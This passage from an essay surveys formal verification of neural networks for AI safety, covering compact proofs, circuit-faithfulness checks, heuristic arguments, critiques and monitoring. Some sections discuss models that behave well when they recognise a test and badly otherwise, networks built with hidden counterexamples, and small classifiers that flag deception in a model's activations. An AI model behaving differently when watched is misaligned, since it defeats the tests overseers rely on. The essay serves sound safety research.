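The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second and loses another 25 points.

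The quality of the explanation also affected the result. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number being looked at. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for models that fit this assumption more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging explanations of a network, because an inaccurate explanation gives a loose bound and a needlessly complicated one gives a long proof.

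The main obstacle, which verifiers also face, is that worst-case error bounds become too loose when combined. The model's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When the team multiplied the matrices first and then simplified the result, the error was small. When they simplified each matrix first and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the error became orders of magnitude too large, which made the proof useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in a real network.

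The guarantee also differs from local robustness in that it covers every possible input, but only on average. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on almost 800,000 unidentified sequences, while the models actually failed on about 13,000. That is a weak assurance for an alignment researcher worried about a rare disaster. The same method can bound other measures of performance, if someone can define them. It still has to work on larger networks, since these models lacked most of the parts of a language model.

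### Proofs about circuits

Hadad and colleagues, a team in Jerusalem that includes Guy Katz, approached the same subject from the verification side. A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. Researchers usually test one by replacing the values in the rest of the network with zeros or averages and checking on sample inputs that the output hardly changes. Hadad's team used α,β-CROWN to check this for every input in a region.

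The small network from the first section, y = h1 + h2, shows why this matters. Near the input (0, 1), x1 − x2 is negative and h2 is 0, so h1 alone seems to be the circuit. The circuit's output equals the network's as long as each input moves by at most 0.5. If each input may move by 0.6, the region includes (0.6, 0.4), where h2 is 0.2 and the circuit's output is 0.2 too low, an error that a test at (0, 1) would not reveal.

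The team turned the question into a normal query by joining the network and a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input. The verifier must then prove that their outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, restoring it if the verifier cannot prove that the rest is still faithful. The components were single neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other data sets.

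The table compares this procedure with the same search using sample inputs. "Faithful" means a circuit stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Data set | Sampling: faithful | Sampling: components | Proof: components | Proof: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
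| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the circuits from the second method were faithful, but that follows from how the search works. The more informative results are that most circuits found by sampling failed and that faithful ones needed only a few more components. Sampling took less than a second.

The values used to replace removed components raise a similar problem. Zeros may never occur in the real network, so a circuit that works with zeros may fail with realistic values. In a second experiment, the verifier checked whether circuits worked with every value that the removed components could take over a region of inputs. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed.

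Researchers also prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but a search that removes one component at a time can stop too early. For example, if a network combines its components with "exclusive or", two equal values cancel, so a circuit with the components x2, x1 and x1 outputs x2. Removing any one component changes the output, but removing both copies of x1 does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search cannot stop too early in this way if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. They also give conditions that ensure this, which require the proof to cover changes to both the input and the replacement values.

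Gross and colleagues used explanations to obtain proofs, while Hadad and colleagues tested explanations by means of proofs. Ladner and Althoff's work on GPT-2 belongs to the same area. All this work appeared within about two years, which suggests that interpretability has given the fields something in common that robustness did not.

### Why there was not more

One explanation is that alignment researchers' main worries are hard to write as properties that a verifier can check. Cordeiro and colleagues sort these properties into three groups: geometric ones such as local robustness, ones that should hold for any input, and ones specific to an application, which are usually ranges of allowed values. "The answer is honest" would belong to the third group, but nobody can express it as a range.

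A verifier doesn't need a definition of deception to catch a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise, because a proof that every output is acceptable would cover the inputs on which the model misbehaves. The difficulty is defining "acceptable" and the set of inputs. Properties about goals are even harder to define, since two systems with different goals can give the same answers for a long time. Such a property would probably have to refer to values computed inside the network. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows that, but the user must know which values to name.

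The second explanation is size, since even GPT-2 is too large for current verifiers. But size cannot be the whole reason, because interpretability researchers often study tiny networks. The transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers, for example, were smaller than many VNN-COMP networks.

Venues and funders also matter. Gross and colleagues thank ARC and several organisations that support alignment researchers, while Ladner and colleagues thank two companies for covering the competition's computing costs and military and other public funders for supporting the research. But safety funders paid for work on certified robustness in its first years and no lasting collaboration followed, which is evidence against giving these factors much weight.

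The first explanation fits the history best. Contact became closer once someone could write down properties that interested both sides, such as the accuracy of a model on a fully defined task or the agreement between a network and its circuit.

### Replacing proofs with estimates

Some alignment researchers think proof is the wrong standard. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC set out an alternative in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They want a method that estimates a quantity from an argument about its structure. The method would assume the quantity's parts are unrelated until somebody points out a connection, and then revise the estimate.

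If there are 100 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01, a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 1. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a total above 0.5 would be extremely unlikely. A verifier that needs the total to stay below 0.5 must return "unknown", while someone using a heuristic argument can conclude that the risk is tiny. Gross and colleagues suggest heuristic arguments as a possible way around their compounding errors.

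It would suit alignment researchers who want to know how likely a model is to do something catastrophic that no test has triggered. Proofs are too demanding for large networks, and sampling can't measure the probability of an event that never occurs in the sample.

The best reply is that errors in neural networks sometimes line up. In an adversarial example, an attacker chooses many tiny changes to an image that all push the output the same way. Assuming independence therefore fails in exactly the case that verifiers were built to handle. ARC's method would revise the estimate once somebody described the connection between the errors, but the user has to find that connection first.

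The early experiments also had mixed results. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to estimate the probability of very rare outputs from small language models. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal values did better than plain sampling, but worse than methods that searched for inputs that produced the rare output.

### Can a proof reach the physical world?

Andrew Dickson objected to the broader hopes for formal proof in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2024. He argued that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the model of the world is accurate. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, nobody has a model of the human body precise enough to prove that a substance is harmless. Even with a good model, someone would have to measure the starting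 conditions. A proof about a machine also stops applying if the owner modifies the machine, so someone would need to keep inspecting it.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can accept most of this. They say explicitly that their guarantee depends on a world model, as all engineering calculations do. The proof about the car holds only if the wind changes no faster than assumed, but the engineer knows this assumption and can measure the wind. A controller without a proof also relies on assumptions, and perhaps nobody has listed them.

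This reply works well for cars and power grids, where engineers have used such models for decades, but less well for biology or human persuasion. Dickson's objection is also weaker when the property concerns only software or a network's outputs, as in VNN-COMP, because those proofs claim much less about the world and so avoid most of the problem of modelling it.

### Verifying the code and leaving the network out

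In his short talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes not deploying the most powerful networks. Instead, people would use them to discover algorithms and then have them write those algorithms as ordinary programs. A person would write the specification, the AI system would write the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small program would check the proof. Tegmark says this checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

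He reports that AI systems' success rate at proving existing programs correct rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. When the system had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His group and the Beneficial AI Foundation are also trying to verify the messaging app Signal.

This approach avoids the hardest technical problem in neural network verification, bounding an attention layer. But somebody still has to write the right specification, as with any AI-written proof, and the success rates don't measure how well people can do that.

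The more basic objection is that some knowledge does not fit into a readable program. People started to train networks for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian because they couldn't write the program themselves. Tegmark accepts that humans can turn only a modest fraction of what they know into code. He conjectures that more capable AI systems will be able to do this with a larger fraction of what they know, but he offers no measurements. Companies would also have to stop deploying networks directly, including chatbots, which are useful mainly because they can answer questions that nobody specified in advance.

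### What network verifiers could contribute

If companies go on deploying networks, a proof about the network itself still has the advantage over testing that it covers inputs no tester thought of. SoundnessBench demonstrates this on a small scale. Its networks have deliberately hidden counterexamples, so they behave well in ordinary tests and badly on the hidden inputs, which is roughly what alignment researchers fear from a deceptive model. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found most of these inputs, while SuperSimple's plain attack found none.

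The comparison is limited because the designers knew the right label for every input and told the verifier which small region to search. An alignment researcher studying a large language model has neither advantage, and the hidden behaviour might appear only in a long and unusual conversation.

Hadad and colleagues argue that methods like theirs will scale to larger models as verifiers improve. That is plausible for circuits, where the property is already precisely defined and the only obstacle is slow computation, but it doesn't follow for honesty or goals.

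A more modest use would be to verify small networks that monitor large ones. Alignment researchers already train simple classifiers to flag signs of deception in a language model's internal activations. Such a classifier can be small enough for current tools to check that small changes in the activations don't switch the warning off. Like the proof for SafeNLP's filters, this proof would not cover the language model that produces the activations. It would also rely on the classifier having learned to detect deception, which researchers can so far establish only by testing it on examples.
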